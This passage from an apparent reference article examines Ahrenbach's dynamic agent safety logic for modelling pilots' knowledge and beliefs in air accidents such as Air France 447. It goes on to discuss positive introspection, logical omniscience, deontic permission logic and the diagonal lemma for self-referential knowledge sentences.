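7. ¬K s ∧ ¬K ¬K s. From lines 4 and 6.

The pilot did not know that the input was safe, and did not know that he did not know it. DASL allows this failure of negative introspection about one particular sentence.

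We can also apply the derivation to each part of s separately, since whoever believes a conjunction believes its parts. The aircraft was not in Normal Law, so the pilot did not know that it was, and was unaware of not knowing. The same holds for the left and middle indicators, but not for the right one, because that part of s was true (if Ahrenbach's assumption is right) and line 4 is missing. A computer could use this to work out which facts to bring to the pilot's attention.

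The result depends heavily on the choice of s. With this choice, line 3 means that the pilot believed the left indicator showed cruising speed, when it was showing something else right in front of him. Letting s be "the aircraft is in Normal Law" would be more plausible, and it is enough for Ahrenbach's account of the accident.

He applies the same seven steps to two other crashes. On Copa Airlines flight 201 in June 1992, faulty wiring made the captain's attitude indicator show a left bank, and he rolled the aircraft 80 degrees to the right, into a dive that killed everyone on board. The safety precondition was that the backup indicator also showed a left bank, which it did not. On Asiana Airlines flight 214 in July 2013, the captain cut the thrust during a badly managed approach to San Francisco, and the aircraft hit an embankment short of the runway. Three passengers died and 187 people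 were injured. Here the safety precondition was that the autothrottle was on. (The formal version does not quite fit the story Ahrenbach tells, in which cutting the thrust is what turned the autothrottle protection off. His derivation has it off already.)

### Unsafe action and the pilot's knowledge

Ahrenbach draws two safety properties from these cases. Unsafety Delivery, ¬pre_s(a) → K ¬pre_s(a), means that if an action is unsafe, the agent knows it is unsafe. Safety Negative Introspection, ¬pre_s(a) → K ¬K pre_s(a), means that if an action is unsafe, the agent at least knows that it does not know the action is safe.

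Unsafety Delivery implies Safety Negative Introspection. By the truth axiom, ¬pre_s(a) → ¬K pre_s(a) is a theorem, so the agent knows it, and K ¬pre_s(a) → K ¬K pre_s(a) follows by distribution. The converse fails in the case of the pilot in the fog. The runway was blocked, and she knew that she did not know it was free, but she did not know that it was blocked.

An agent does not do a if it knows that pre_s(a) is false, or if it knows that it does not know pre_s(a). Suppose the agent does a. It then believes pre_s(a) by PR, so by belief consistency it does not believe ¬pre_s(a), and therefore does not know ¬pre_s(a). The contrapositive is K ¬pre_s(a) → ¬⟨a⟩true, which Ahrenbach also derives. The same argument with lines 3, 5 and 6 gives K ¬K pre_s(a) → ¬⟨a⟩true. So in DASL, making the pilot realize that he could not be sure of being in Normal Law would be enough to prevent the action.

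Ahrenbach wants to build a monitor based on this. It would compare each control input with the aircraft's configuration. If the input's safety precondition was false, the monitor would infer which readings the pilot was unaware of and dim everything else on the display until the inputs improved. He says a prototype was under construction.

In DASL, an agent that knows it does not know an action to be safe never takes that action, whether or not the action is safe (K ¬K pre_s(a) → ¬⟨a⟩true). People often take actions that they know might be unsafe, and pilots in an emergency may have no alternative.

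### The Coq proof

Ahrenbach also checked the Air France derivation in Coq, a proof assistant that accepts a proof only if every step follows from the given definitions and axioms. He proved the result for this accident and then a general version for any pilot, input and configuration. In the general version, a pilot who performs an action whose safety precondition is false does not know that the precondition holds, and does not know that they lack this knowledge.

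Ahrenbach defines the static part of the logic in Coq axiom by axiom, omitting B φ → K B φ, which the derivation does not use. But Ahrenbach introduces [a] and [a,S] as parameters with no truth clauses and states their axioms separately. The Coq proof therefore establishes that the conclusion follows from PR, but not that PR is true in the models that the rest of the paper describes.

The encoding has a problem that such a proof can fail to reveal. The precondition for the nose-up input, pre(a), is the actual configuration, with Alternate Law 2, while the safety precondition, pre_s(a), is a configuration with Normal Law. No aircraft is in both modes at once, so pre_s(a) is incompatible with pre(a) instead of being a stricter version of it. The update is defined only where pre(a) is true, so the input could not be made safely in any world. By PR, anyone who made it would believe a contradiction.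 We can avoid this by having pre(a) require only that the controls respond.

### Is PR sound?

Ahrenbach's paper gives a proof that PR is valid in every model that meets certain conditions, but the proof contains an error. The calculations in the rest of this part, including the counterexample and the corrected condition, are this reference's own.

His condition for PR is that if a belief arrow runs from w to v, and doing a safely leads from v to some world u, then doing a leads from w to u. The proof starts from a world v that is compatible with the agent's beliefs at w and where [a,S]φ is true. It needs to show that [a]φ is true at w, i.e. that φ holds wherever a leads from w. This would follow if every world that a reaches from w were safely reachable from v, but the condition gives only the converse. So a might also reach other worlds from w, and the proof doesn't show that φ holds there.

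A model with one world refutes the claim. The world has a knowledge arrow and a belief arrow to itself, and a is possible but unsafe there. The model meets all of Ahrenbach's conditions, and it meets the condition for PR trivially because no safe execution exists. But PR fails, because ⟨a⟩true is true and B⟨a,S⟩true is false.

PR is a Sahlqvist formula if we treat each pair of a model and a world as a single point, so we can read off the condition that it does need:

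*If a belief arrow runs from w to v, and a leads from w to w′, then doing a safely leads from v to w′.*

Under the update described above, this almost never holds. Action a leads from w to (w,a) and from v to (v,a), which are the same world only if v = w. So an agent could act only if it had exactly one belief arrow, running to the actual world. All of its beliefs would then be true and every action open to it would be safe, so the Air France case could not arise.

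PR implies that the agent believes an action would have whatever result it actually has. If φ is "the aircraft is stalling" and the nose-up input in fact leads to a stall, PR implies that the pilot believes he can make the input safely and that the aircraft will then be stalling. We can see that this is wrong without any models, because an agent with a false belief about the aircraft will usually have false beliefs about what its inputs will do, and PR does not allow for that.

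Fortunately, the accident cases use only one instance of PR, the one with "true" in place of φ:

⟨a⟩true → B pre_s(a)

This weaker axiom requires only that wherever a is possible, a is safe at every world compatible with the agent's beliefs. In one model that meets this condition, n means that the aircraft is in Normal Law, the nose-up input is possible at both worlds, and its safety precondition is n.

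| World | n | Knowledge arrows to | Belief arrows to | K n | B n | K ¬K n |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | true | 1 | 1 | true | true | false |
| 2 | false | 1, 2 | 1 | false | true | false |

World 2 represents the accident. The pilot can pull the nose up and wrongly believes that it is safe. He does not know n, and he does not know that he does not know it. All the static axioms of DASL hold in this model, so the premises of the Air France derivation are consistent with the weaker axiom, but they are not consistent with full PR. The input does not change the mode, so ⟨a⟩¬n is true at world 2, and PR would require the pilot to believe that after a safe input the aircraft is not in Normal Law, when in fact he believes that it is.

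Under the weaker axiom, an agent that does a and believes that φ would follow from a still believes that it can do a safely with φ as the result. It believes ⟨a,S⟩true by the weaker axiom and [a,S]φ by SP, and together these imply ⟨a,S⟩φ. The agent's expectations now come from its own beliefs, as they should, rather than from what actually happens.

The same model shows a problem for the monitor. Suppose the computer truthfully announces that the aircraft is not in Normal Law. The announcement is possible only at world 2, so the updated model contains only that world. The pilot now knows ¬n. But his only belief arrow from world 2 ran to world 1, which the update removed, so he has no belief arrows left and belief consistency fails. The update can remove possibilities from an agent's beliefs but cannot restore any that the agent had ruled out. Correcting a false belief requires a method of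 belief revision, which the logic does not include. Fouillard, Sabouret and colleagues use one in their logical model of the same accident, which explains a pilot's behaviour as a sequence of minimal revisions to his beliefs.

### Can do and does

Line 2 of the derivation is ⟨a⟩true, which Ahrenbach interprets to mean that the precondition of a is satisfied and that the pilot executes a. By the truth clause, the formula is equivalent to pre(a). It means only that the precondition is satisfied, so it was already true before the pilot acted.

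Dynamic logic in general can express what will result if someone performs an action, but not that anyone actually performs it. Meyer (2019) concedes in *Deontic Dynamic Logic* that reasoning in dynamic logic is hypothetical in this way.

Read literally, the DASL formula ⟨a⟩true → B pre_s(a) means that the agent believes every action open to it is safe. A pilot who can pull the nose up or push it down would have to believe that both are safe, even if he is doing neither. And K ¬pre_s(a) → ¬⟨a⟩true would mean that a pilot cannot make an input he knows is dangerous.

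One possible reply is to include the performance of the action in its precondition, so that pre(a) is true only where the agent is doing a. Then ⟨a⟩true means that the action happens. But pre_s(a) has to be stricter than pre(a), so it would also be false whenever the agent is not doing a, even if a would be safe. Unsafety Delivery would then no longer be about unsafe actions only.

It seems better to have separate operators for what can happen and what does. Herzig and colleagues describe a logic by Emiliano Lorini and Robert Demolombe that has both. One operator means that there is a possible execution of a after which φ is true, and the other means that the agent performs a and φ is true afterwards. The logic links them with the principle that an agent can do whatever it does. We could then replace the weaker axiom with "if the agent performs a, it believes pre_s(a)". Line 2 would become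 a statement about what the pilot did, and the other six lines would stay the same. Pilots would again be able to do things they know to be dangerous, even though the axiom implies that they never will.

Stit logics do not have this difficulty, because "the agent sees to it that φ" is about the choice the agent is actually making. But they usually lack action names to which a safety precondition could be attached. According to Herzig and colleagues, some recent work combines stit with knowledge and adds names for choices and action tokens. Such a logic might offer another way to formulate the axiom.

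### Reckless and desperate agents

Even if ⟨a⟩true did mean that the agent does a, an agent can act without believing that the action is safe. A reckless pilot may not care whether it is safe. A pilot with both engines out may land on a river because every other option is worse. A startled pilot may pull back on the stick before forming any belief about the flight mode.

To handle the desperate pilot, we can define an action as safe if no available alternative is safer. The pilot who lands on the river then satisfies the axiom, because she believes that she is doing the safest thing she can. But this definition makes it harder to establish that an action was unsafe. Line 1 of the derivation would require comparing the action with everything else the pilot could have done, not just checking the instruments.

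That reply does not help with the reckless pilot. Ahrenbach describes his agents as "minimally rational", which suggests treating the axiom as a presumption about trained pilots who want to land safely. The derivation then shows only that either the pilot was unaware of his ignorance or the presumption was false in his case. This may be enough for a monitor, since a warning is appropriate either way, but it is not enough for an accident investigation, where much of the work is finding out which was true.

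The startled pilot is the most important case for Air France 447. Ahrenbach writes that a mistaken belief in Normal Law is the only explanation for the pilot's inputs. I doubt the evidence supports a claim that strong. BTW Media's summary of the French investigation lists destabilizing inputs and a failure to identify the stall, but also limited training and the way the cockpit's indications and warnings worked. Fouillard and colleagues note that the stall alarm rang more than 75 times without the pilots identifying the situation. Their model computes several mental states that could explain what the pilots did, each of which may correspond to a cognitive bias. DASL allows only one explanation because the axiom excludes the others in advance.

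### Safe action and permitted action

Logicians who study norms had already added to dynamic logic a distinction like the one between doing and doing safely. In 1988 Meyer proposed a version of deontic logic, the logic of obligation and permission, that uses a special atom V to mark states in which someone has violated a rule. He took this idea from Alan Ross Anderson. An action a is forbidden if it always leads to a violation, written [a]V, and permitted if it is not forbidden, written ⟨a⟩¬V.

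We can translate this into DASL by reading V as "the aircraft is in danger" and defining pre_s(a) as ⟨a⟩¬V. Safety then depends on the outcome of the action, whereas Ahrenbach's safety preconditions describe the situation before it. The translation explains why an action is unsafe, but it requires us to know what the action will lead to. A flight manual, by contrast, lists conditions so that a pilot can tell whether an input is safe without predicting the result.

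Meyer's definition of permission is weak, because an action with several possible outcomes is permitted if just one of them is free of violations. If posting a letter is permitted, then so is posting it or burning it. Strong permission, [a]¬V, requires every outcome to be free of violations. Safety should be defined in the strong sense, since an input that might stall the aircraft is not safe. In DASL the two definitions agree for any action that is possible, because each token has only one outcome.

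Strong permission has its own paradox. As Meyer points out, if firing a gun is strongly permitted, so is firing it while aiming at the president. He solves this by specifying a context, meaning a set of actions to consider, and granting the permission only within it. Safety also depends on what else is being done. A nose-up input may be safe by itself but not while the other pilot is cutting the thrust. DASL has no operation for combining actions, so its safety preconditions would have to include what the other pilot is doing. Ahrenbach intends to extend the case study to the moment when the two Air France pilots gave conflicting inputs. He thinks the computer could have inferred from those inputs that neither pilot was aware of what the other was doing.

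Ron van der Meyden raised a different objection to Meyer's logic. Permission in that logic depends only on the final state, so killing the president and then opening a door is permitted as long as opening the door is permitted once the president is dead. Van der Meyden's *The Dynamic Logic of Permission* (1996) develops a logic that can express free choice permission as well as the absence of a prohibition. His models designate individual steps as permitted, and a sequence is permitted only if every step in it is. Csirmaz, in *Multi-level permission*, explains the logic's two main operators. The first is true when some permitted execution of an action leads to φ. The second is true when all executions of the action that lead to φ are permitted, which gives the agent a free choice among them.

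DASL is closer to van der Meyden's logic than to Meyer's. Its safe steps are a subset of its possible steps, as his permitted steps are, and ⟨a,S⟩φ corresponds to his "some permitted execution of a leads to φ". SP holds in both logics for the same reason. DASL also passes the test of the president and the door, because ⟨a,S⟩⟨b,S⟩true requires a to be safe now and b to be safe after a. The main difference is that van der Meyden's models stipulate which steps are permitted, while in DASL a formula determines which are safe. This allows an agent in DASL to know, or be wrong about, whether an action is safe.

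Csirmaz extends van der Meyden's logic with degrees of confidence. Each step has a degree, and a sequence has the lowest degree among its steps (or, if degrees are not all comparable, the greatest lower bound of its steps' degrees). These degrees could represent the desperate pilot better than a simple division into safe and unsafe. She would choose the action she believes has the highest degree, however low.

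Neither Meyer's logic nor van der Meyden's has anything like PR, and it would be strange if they did, since people break rules knowingly and much of deontic logic is about what they should do next. A standard example is the rule that if you kill someone, you ought to do it gently. The corresponding advice for pilots would be to make any unsafe input in the least dangerous way. A pilot in DASL can never use such advice, because PR rules out knowingly making an unsafe input.

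## What such a logic should satisfy

A pilot in DASL never knowingly makes an unsafe input, although real pilots sometimes do. Whether this is a defect depends on what we want from the logic. Ahrenbach wants to model human-like agents, and in his paper on Löb-safe logics he requires four things of them: their knowledge is true, they do not always know whether they know something, they do not believe inconsistencies, and they have strong evidence for their beliefs. Other criteria in the literature concern how knowledge, belief and action relate to each other, and the quality of the logic itself.

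### The criteria

The least controversial requirement is true knowledge, which means that whatever an agent knows is true. A logic fails this requirement if it doesn't require its knowledge arrows to be reflexive. Ahrenbach briefly considers giving up the truth axiom, but leaves this to future work because it would need a robust philosophical defence. The accident cases also rely on the axiom.

There is a technical reason to require consistent beliefs as well as a philosophical one. If an agent with a normal belief operator believes p ∧ ¬p, it believes every sentence, because everything follows from a contradiction. We then can't use its beliefs to predict what it will do. People do have conflicting beliefs, and Solaki (2017), in *Steps out of Logical Omniscience*, counts belief consistency among the debatable axioms. Ahrenbach replies that without it the logic would merely describe the psychology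 of agents who sometimes contradict themselves, and no longer be a standard of correct reasoning. This is a little awkward for him, since he rejects negative introspection on the grounds that it is untrue of humans.

Knowledge should entail belief, but the two should not coincide. In the fusion of S5 and KD45, knowledge does not entail belief. Adding K φ → B φ and Strong Belief to the fusion makes the two coincide, as the collapse proof shows. If a logic has a model in which the agent has a false belief, then knowledge and belief do not coincide in that logic.

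The requirement of evidence is harder to put into symbols. Ahrenbach writes its weaker version as B φ → ¬K ¬K φ, which means that an agent believes φ only if, for all it knows, it knows φ. This excludes the pilot in the fog, who knows that she is only assuming the runway is free. But a pilot with a baseless hunch can also satisfy the formula, as long as nothing she knows reveals that it is a hunch.

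Johan van Benthem and Eric Pacuit's evidence logic, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes, represents each piece of evidence as a set of worlds. A piece of evidence supports φ if φ is true at every world in the set. The agent believes φ if every maximal consistent combination of its evidence supports φ. Suppose a pilot's left airspeed indicator shows a very low speed and the right one shows cruising speed. She has evidence for each speed but cannot consistently combine the two readings, so she believes neither. If two pieces of evidence are compatible, she may believe a conjunction that neither supports alone.

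The remaining property on Ahrenbach's list is that agents do not always know whether they know something. Read literally, this excludes S5 but not S4, because an S4 agent can fail to know something without knowing that it doesn't. A more general criterion is that the agent should have no better access to its own mind than people have to theirs, which puts positive introspection in question too. Similarly, the agent should not draw more conclusions than people can.

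Action should depend on what the agent believes about safety, because otherwise an observer could infer nothing about a pilot's beliefs from how the pilot uses the controls. A logic that has action and belief operators but no axiom linking them does not meet this requirement. *A Knowledge-based Treatment of Human-Automation Systems* (2013) adds that the pilot should know there is a problem whenever the system departs from its specifications. This resembles Unsafety Delivery. Logics of belief, desire and intention link action to the mind differently. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's discussion, intending something should imply desiring it, but it is less clear that someone who intends to write a book must believe that she will write it. With an operator for desire, we could at least describe the reckless pilot, whom DASL leaves out.

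The logic should also be sound and complete. If it is unsound, the monitor may conclude that a pilot has a mental state that does not follow from the facts. When something can't be derived in an incomplete logic, the reason may be only that an axiom is missing. Sahlqvist's theorem covers all the axioms of S5, S4, Kraus and Lehmann's system, Stalnaker's system and static DASL, so each system is sound and complete for its frames.

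Full DASL is not complete. Ahrenbach's soundness proof refers to reduction axioms, but his list of axioms omits them. In dynamic epistemic logic, these axioms turn statements about what holds after an action into statements about the present. Without them, the logic cannot prove even [a](p ∧ q) → [a]p, which is valid. To see this, take one world with a knowledge arrow and a belief arrow to itself, and treat every formula that begins with [a] or [a,S] as an atom. Let [a](p ∧ q) and [a,S](p ∧ q) be true and all other such formulas false. Then every axiom on the list holds, but [a](p ∧ q) → [a]p is false.

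Finally, the language should be able to express whatever the agent can think, including thoughts about other people's knowledge, about what everyone in a group knows, and about the agent itself. The formula K_i K_i p expresses a thought of this last kind, but the languages described so far cannot express "I do not know this very sentence."

### Hintikka's defence of positive introspection

Hintikka derives positive introspection from a condition on compatibility. He holds that if an agent knows p, then any statement q compatible with everything it knows is also compatible with K p, the statement that the agent knows p. Suppose the agent knows p, and let q be ¬K p. Since ¬K p is not compatible with K p, it is not compatible with everything the agent knows. The agent therefore knows that it knows p.

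The condition is plausible if knowledge requires conclusive evidence in Hintikka's sense. An agent who knows p could then rule out any situation in which it did not know p. In a model, transitivity of the knowledge arrows ensures that the agent knows at least as much at every world they reach as at the world they start from.

We can also think of positive introspection as something an agent achieves by reflection. *Group knowledge and individual introspection* (2023) defines an operation that takes an agent's knowledge at some time and adds what the agent can infer by positive introspection. The result always satisfies the axiom, remains true, and contains everything the agent knew before. Applying the operation again adds nothing. An agent who knows at least as much as another may no longer do so after both have reflected.

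On this account, someone who lacks positive introspection could acquire it by thinking harder. Williamson argues that in some cases no amount of thinking would help.

### The margin-for-error argument

Suppose a pilot judges by eye how far away another aircraft is. Her estimates are accurate to within 3 km, so when the true distance is d km, she cannot rule out any distance from d − 3 to d + 3 km. The other aircraft is 20 km away. Let q be "the other aircraft is at least 10 km away".

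She knows q only if q is true at every distance she cannot exclude, so the aircraft must be at least 13 km away. To know that she knows q, she must be able to exclude every distance below 13 km, which requires a distance of at least 16 km. Each further K costs another 3 km:

| Formula | True from |
|---|---|
| q | 10 km |
| K q | 13 km |
| K K q | 16 km |
| K K K q | 19 km |
| K K K K q | 22 km |

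At 20 km the first four formulas are true and the last is false. She has three levels of knowledge but not the fourth, so positive introspection fails for the formula K K q.

A defender of positive introspection might reject this model, but Williamson's argument does not depend on a model. It uses the margin principle that if the pilot knows the distance is at least m, it is at least m + 3. If the distance were only m + 2, it could easily have been m − 1 without looking any different to her. She would then have had the same belief and been wrong, so her actual belief would be true partly by luck and would not be knowledge.

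Suppose she knows this principle about herself, perhaps from an eye test. With positive introspection, we can reason as follows:

1. She knows that the distance is at least 10 km.
2. By positive introspection, she knows that she knows this.
3. She knows that if she knows it, the distance is at least 13 km. By distribution, she knows that the distance is at least 13 km.
4. Repeating steps 2 and 3 gives her knowledge that it is at least 16 km, then 19 km, then 22 km.
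5. By the truth axiom, the distance is at least 22 km. But it is 20 km.

The assumptions are the truth axiom, distribution, the margin principle, her knowledge of that principle, and positive introspection. Williamson gives up the last.

The same reasoning causes a problem for DASL, even though its knowledge operator lacks positive introspection. Suppose the pilot believes that the distance is at least 10 km, and also believes the margin principle. By Strong Belief she believes that she knows the distance is at least 10 km, so she believes that it is at least 13 km. The argument can be repeated past 22 km, because beliefs need not be true, so she ends up believing that the distance is at least 1,000 km. If she also believes that she could not see an aircraft 1,000 km away, her beliefs are inconsistent. An agent with Strong Belief therefore cannot have ordinary beliefs about a distance and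 also accept that its knowledge has a margin for error. I think this is a better reason to give up Strong Belief than the remark that it is overconfident.

### Replies

A defender of positive introspection would most naturally reject the margin principle. Suppose the pilot instead reads the distance from a digital display, which shows 20 km and is never wrong by more than 3 km. She knows that the distance is between 17 and 23 km. Even if it is exactly 17 km, she knows that it is at least 17 km, so the margin principle is false. The worlds compatible with her knowledge are just those where the display shows 20 km, and she has the same knowledge at all of them, so both positive and negative introspection hold.

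This works because she can read the display exactly. Williamson argues that people lack such exact access to how things look or feel to them, and her visual impression of a distant aircraft does not give her a number. I think the two cases show that whether positive introspection holds depends on where the information comes from. A logic for pilots who read instruments and look out of the window should therefore allow positive introspection without having it as an axiom.

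Another reply starts from how knowledge behaves when we suppose or learn something new. According to a principle called Knowledge Preservation, an agent that knows p and does not know ¬q still knows p after revising its knowledge with q. *Iteration and Preservation*, a thesis on such principles, shows that positive introspection follows from Knowledge Preservation and a weak-looking condition on conditional knowledge, which forbids an agent from knowing p on the supposition that it does not know p. A simple version of the derivation resembles Hintikka's. Suppose the agent knows p but does not know that it knows p. Then, by Knowledge Preservation, it still knows p after revising its knowledge with ¬K p, which violates the condition.

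We can test this on the pilot who judges by eye, with the other aircraft now 14 km away. She cannot exclude distances from 11 to 17 km, so she knows q. She does not know that she knows q, because she cannot exclude 11 or 12 km, and at those distances she would not know q. If she supposes that she does not know q, only 11 and 12 km remain, and q is true at both. On that supposition she therefore still accepts q, which means she accepts the odd sentence "it is at least 10 km away, but I do not know that". Someone who sides with Williamson can accept this oddity or give up Knowledge Preservation. The thesis points out that abandoning a belief may sometimes be better than accepting a sentence of this kind, even though the sentence is consistent.

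Defenders also appeal to how people talk. "The runway is free, but I don't know whether I know that it is" sounds wrong. Positive introspection can explain this if people should assert only what they know, because a speaker who knew the first part would know that she knew it, and the second part would be false. But *Iteration and Preservation* objects that this explanation also rules out saying "I don't know whether I know that the runway is free" by itself, which people do without sounding odd. To know this, the speaker must know ¬K K p. Positive introspection makes ¬K K p → ¬K p a theorem, so she would also know ¬K p. Then she would know whether she knows p, which contradicts what she said. The thesis instead proposes that it sounds odd to assert p and then mention a possibility that would defeat one's knowledge of p, whether or not that possibility is about knowledge.

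Most epistemologists who like the axiom defend only a weaker form of it. One candidate is that if an agent knows φ, it is *possible* for the agent to know that it knows φ. This is close to Hintikka's reading of K as what a person could come to know. But Liu and San argue that even this is too strong. Let φ be "p, and I do not know that I know p". Nobody can know that they know φ, because they would then know that they know p, and φ would be false. The weaker form then implies that nobody can know φ either. But an examinee may know a date, have no opinion on whether she knows it, and be aware of having no opinion, in which case she seems to know φ.

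*Iteration and Preservation* replies that arguments of this form would also refute weakened versions of many other principles, including the principle that people know what follows from their knowledge. It would be strange if all of these were wrong. The thesis adds that the weakenings philosophers actually defend are weaker than "it is possible to know that one knows", so the argument does not apply to them.

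### Logical omniscience

Williamson's argument also used distribution, which has a problem of its own. Together with necessitation, it makes the agent logically omniscient. Suppose χ follows from φ and ψ, so that φ → (ψ → χ) is a theorem. By necessitation, the agent knows this theorem. Distributing K twice gives K φ → (K ψ → K χ), so an agent who knows φ and ψ also knows χ. *An Epistemic Perspective on Agent Awareness* (2025) proves the general case by induction on the number of premises. The proof uses no axiom about truth or introspection, so the result holds for any normal operator, including belief.

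Solaki gives two examples of why this is unrealistic. A brilliant mathematician may know all the axioms of set theory without knowing everything that follows from them. If players knew every consequence of the state of a game, they would play a winning strategy whenever they had one, which would make many games pointless.

Omniscience also affects the analysis of accidents. Suppose a pilot has read that the aircraft is in Alternate Law 2 and has learned that a hard nose-up input is unsafe in that mode, but under pressure does not conclude that the input is unsafe now. In DASL he knows that it is unsafe, and so he does not make it. If he does make it, DASL implies that he lacked one of the two facts. The monitor might then draw his attention to a reading he has already seen, when he needs to be told that the input is unsafe.

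The simplest response is to treat the agent as an idealization. This is reasonable when the inferences are short or when we want to know what someone's information implies. But we cannot use it to work out which conclusions a person will reach in time, and Solaki argues against the usual justifications for it.

Ronald Fagin and Joseph Halpern instead separate implicit from explicit knowledge. Implicit knowledge is the usual K. Explicit knowledge also requires the agent to be aware of the sentence, and a model lists the sentences the agent is aware of. The pilot may then explicitly know both premises but not the conclusion. However, an agent who is aware of a theorem still explicitly knows it, so a mathematician wondering about a provable conjecture already knows that it is true. The lists are also arbitrary unless we add conditions, so an agent might be aware of p ∧ q but not of q ∧ p.

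Lorini and Romero, in *Decision Procedures for Epistemic Logic Exploiting Belief Bases*, start from the agent's belief base, the sentences it explicitly believes, and define its implicit beliefs as whatever follows from the base. Their procedures for checking whether a formula is satisfiable need only polynomial memory. But explicit beliefs obey hardly any logical laws, so we can infer little from one explicit belief about the others.

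Other philosophers add impossible worlds, where the laws of logic fail. If the agent cannot rule out a world where the premises of a valid argument are true and the conclusion is false, it does not know the conclusion. It is hard to decide which impossible worlds to admit. If we admit all of them, the agent may fail to know even p when it knows p ∧ q. If we exclude worlds that break some very simple rule, the agent knows whatever follows from its knowledge by any number of uses of that rule. Long proofs consist of simple steps, so excluding the worlds that break any of a few simple rules is enough to make the agent logically omniscient again.

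To avoid this, we can model reasoning as taking time. *A Knowledge-based Treatment of Human-Automation Systems* gives the example of a pilot on final approach who starts with a few propositions about the aircraft. She infers that it is not configured for landing, adds this to the set, and then infers from the enlarged set that she must abandon the approach and go around. Her knowledge consists of what she has inferred so far. Solaki develops two general systems of this type. One treats reasoning steps as transitions between worlds, and the other uses impossible worlds and has an extension in which reasoning consumes resources. Both allow an agent to be competent without being omniscient, but we have to specify which inferences the agent can make and how demanding they are. Nobody has reliable figures for a pilot in an emergency.

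### How the systems compare

In the table, "evidence" means the formula B φ → ¬K ¬K φ. A dash means that the system has no belief operator.

| Criterion | S5 | S4 | Kraus and Lehmann | Stalnaker | DASL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge is true | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Beliefs are consistent | – | – | yes | yes | yes, but an update can destroy consistency |
| Knowledge entails belief without collapse | – | – | yes | yes | yes |
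| Beliefs require evidence | – | – | no | yes | yes |
| Realistic introspection about knowledge | no (4 and 5) | partly (4 only) | no (4 and 5) | partly (4 only) | yes |
| Realistic introspection about belief | – | – | no | no | no |
| Realistic inference | no | no | no | no | no |
| Action depends on beliefs about safety | no | no | no | no | yes, with the weaker form of PR |
| Sound and complete | yes | yes | yes | yes | static part only |

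The negative ratings for introspection about belief come from B φ → K B φ, which all three systems with belief include. Williamson's argument also applies to beliefs. If a pilot slowly loses confidence that the runway is free, there is a last moment when she still believes it, and she probably cannot tell that moment from the next.

DASL does best on the criteria about human limitations and action and worst on the formal ones, partly because it covers more. The other four systems have no actions, so they have no updates that could make beliefs inconsistent.

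Some of the criteria conflict. If an agent can have false beliefs and its beliefs require evidence in Ahrenbach's sense, negative introspection for knowledge must fail, so the agent cannot always know whether it knows something. With negative introspection, the agent would know whatever it believes, as in the collapse proof, and so could have no false beliefs.

Realistic inference conflicts with the purpose of the accident derivations, which is to infer a pilot's state of mind from one input. An observer can do this only because the axioms determine so much of that state. If we allow the pilot to miss consequences of his own beliefs, the seven-line derivation for Air France 447 fails at the steps that assume he applies the safety precondition correctly, unless we add assumptions about how well he reasons. Consistency also conflicts with realism, because real people have contradictory beliefs,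 and a normal operator can represent such a person only as believing everything.

A more expressive language makes validity harder to check. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that checking whether a formula of basic multi-agent epistemic logic is valid takes a polynomial amount of memory, but that it takes exponential time once the logic has an operator for common knowledge (everyone knows φ, everyone knows that everyone knows φ, and so on). Some combinations of two decidable logics are undecidable, which means that no procedure can settle every question of validity in them.

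## How sentences about one's own knowledge enter the logic

The languages described so far have no formula that refers to itself the way the sentence "I do not know this very sentence" does. Their formulas are finite strings built up from atoms, and K ψ is longer than ψ, so K ψ can't be part of ψ.

In S5 and KD45, no formula is provably equivalent to the statement that the agent does not know or believe it, even though a formula could be equivalent to a statement about itself without containing itself. In a model with a single world and an arrow from that world to itself, K ψ is true exactly when ψ is, so ψ ↔ ¬K ψ is false for every ψ. All theorems of S5 are true in this model, so ψ ↔ ¬K ψ is never a theorem. The same argument works for B in KD45. (It fails for a logic that has Löb's formula □(□φ → φ) → □φ as an axiom, where ¬□(p ∧ ¬p) is provably equivalent to the statement that the agent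 does not believe ¬□(p ∧ ¬p).) According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Reference and Paradox* (2008), this is how modal operators generally avoid the paradoxes, which also makes them less expressive.

We can add such sentences to the logic by turning knowledge into a predicate of sentences and giving the language enough arithmetic to describe its own formulas, or by keeping the operators and adding the equivalences as axioms.

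### Operators and predicates

An operator attaches to a sentence, while a predicate attaches to a name or a variable. If ⌜p⌝ is a name of the sentence p, then K(⌜p⌝) means that the agent knows p. Bolander (2003), in *Logical Theories for Agent Introspection*, uses a variable to express "Bill knows everything Sue knows" as ∀x (K_Sue(x) → K_Bill(x)). With operators alone, we would need an endless list: if Sue knows p, so does Bill; if Sue knows q, so does Bill; and so on. "Some of my beliefs are false" also needs a variable.

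English seems to treat knowledge and belief as predicates. In "Mary believes Goldbach's conjecture", the conjecture is referred to by name, as it is in "Goldbach's conjecture is true". Nicolai and Stern, in *A Guide to the Unified Approach to Truth, Modality, and Paradox*, find it surprising that logicians usually formalize truth as a predicate but belief as an operator. This difference makes it unclear how to formalize "Everything Mary believes is true", because "everything" must range over objects of both belief and truth.

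Predicates also avoid logical omniscience. As Bolander explains, a predicate can apply to any set of sentences, so an agent may know p ∧ q without knowing q ∧ p. But validity is harder to check with predicates. Propositional modal logics such as S5 are decidable, while first-order logic has only a procedure that finds a proof if one exists and may otherwise run forever. Some philosophers also prefer operators because they think people believe propositions, not sentences.

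The most serious objection to predicates is a result Richard Montague published in 1963. A theory that includes some arithmetic is inconsistent if its knowledge predicate obeys both the truth axiom and necessitation.

### The diagonal lemma

Kurt Gödel found a way to give every formula a name in the language of arithmetic. In the version Bolander uses, each symbol has a number, and the code of a string is 2 to the power of its first symbol's number, times 3 to the power of its second, times 5 to the power of its third, and so on through the primes. For example, ¬ has the number 9 and an opening bracket has 3, so the string "¬(" has the code 2⁹ × 3³ = 13,824. We can recover the string from the code because every number has only one prime factorization. The name of a formula is the numeral for its code.

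A sentence's name is the numeral for its code, written as a 0 preceded by that many successor symbols. This numeral is longer than the sentence itself, so no sentence can contain its own name. The diagonal lemma avoids this problem by using a description of the sentence in place of its name.

The idea works in English too. To diagonalize a phrase that contains the letter x, replace the x with the whole phrase in quotation marks. Diagonalizing "x is short" gives "'x is short' is short". Now diagonalize the phrase "the pilot does not know the diagonalization of x":

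*The pilot does not know the diagonalization of "the pilot does not know the diagonalization of x".*

The sentence in italics means that the pilot does not know a certain sentence. To find that sentence, we diagonalize the quoted phrase, and the result is the sentence in italics itself. So the sentence in italics is true exactly when the pilot does not know it, even though it does not contain the words "this sentence".

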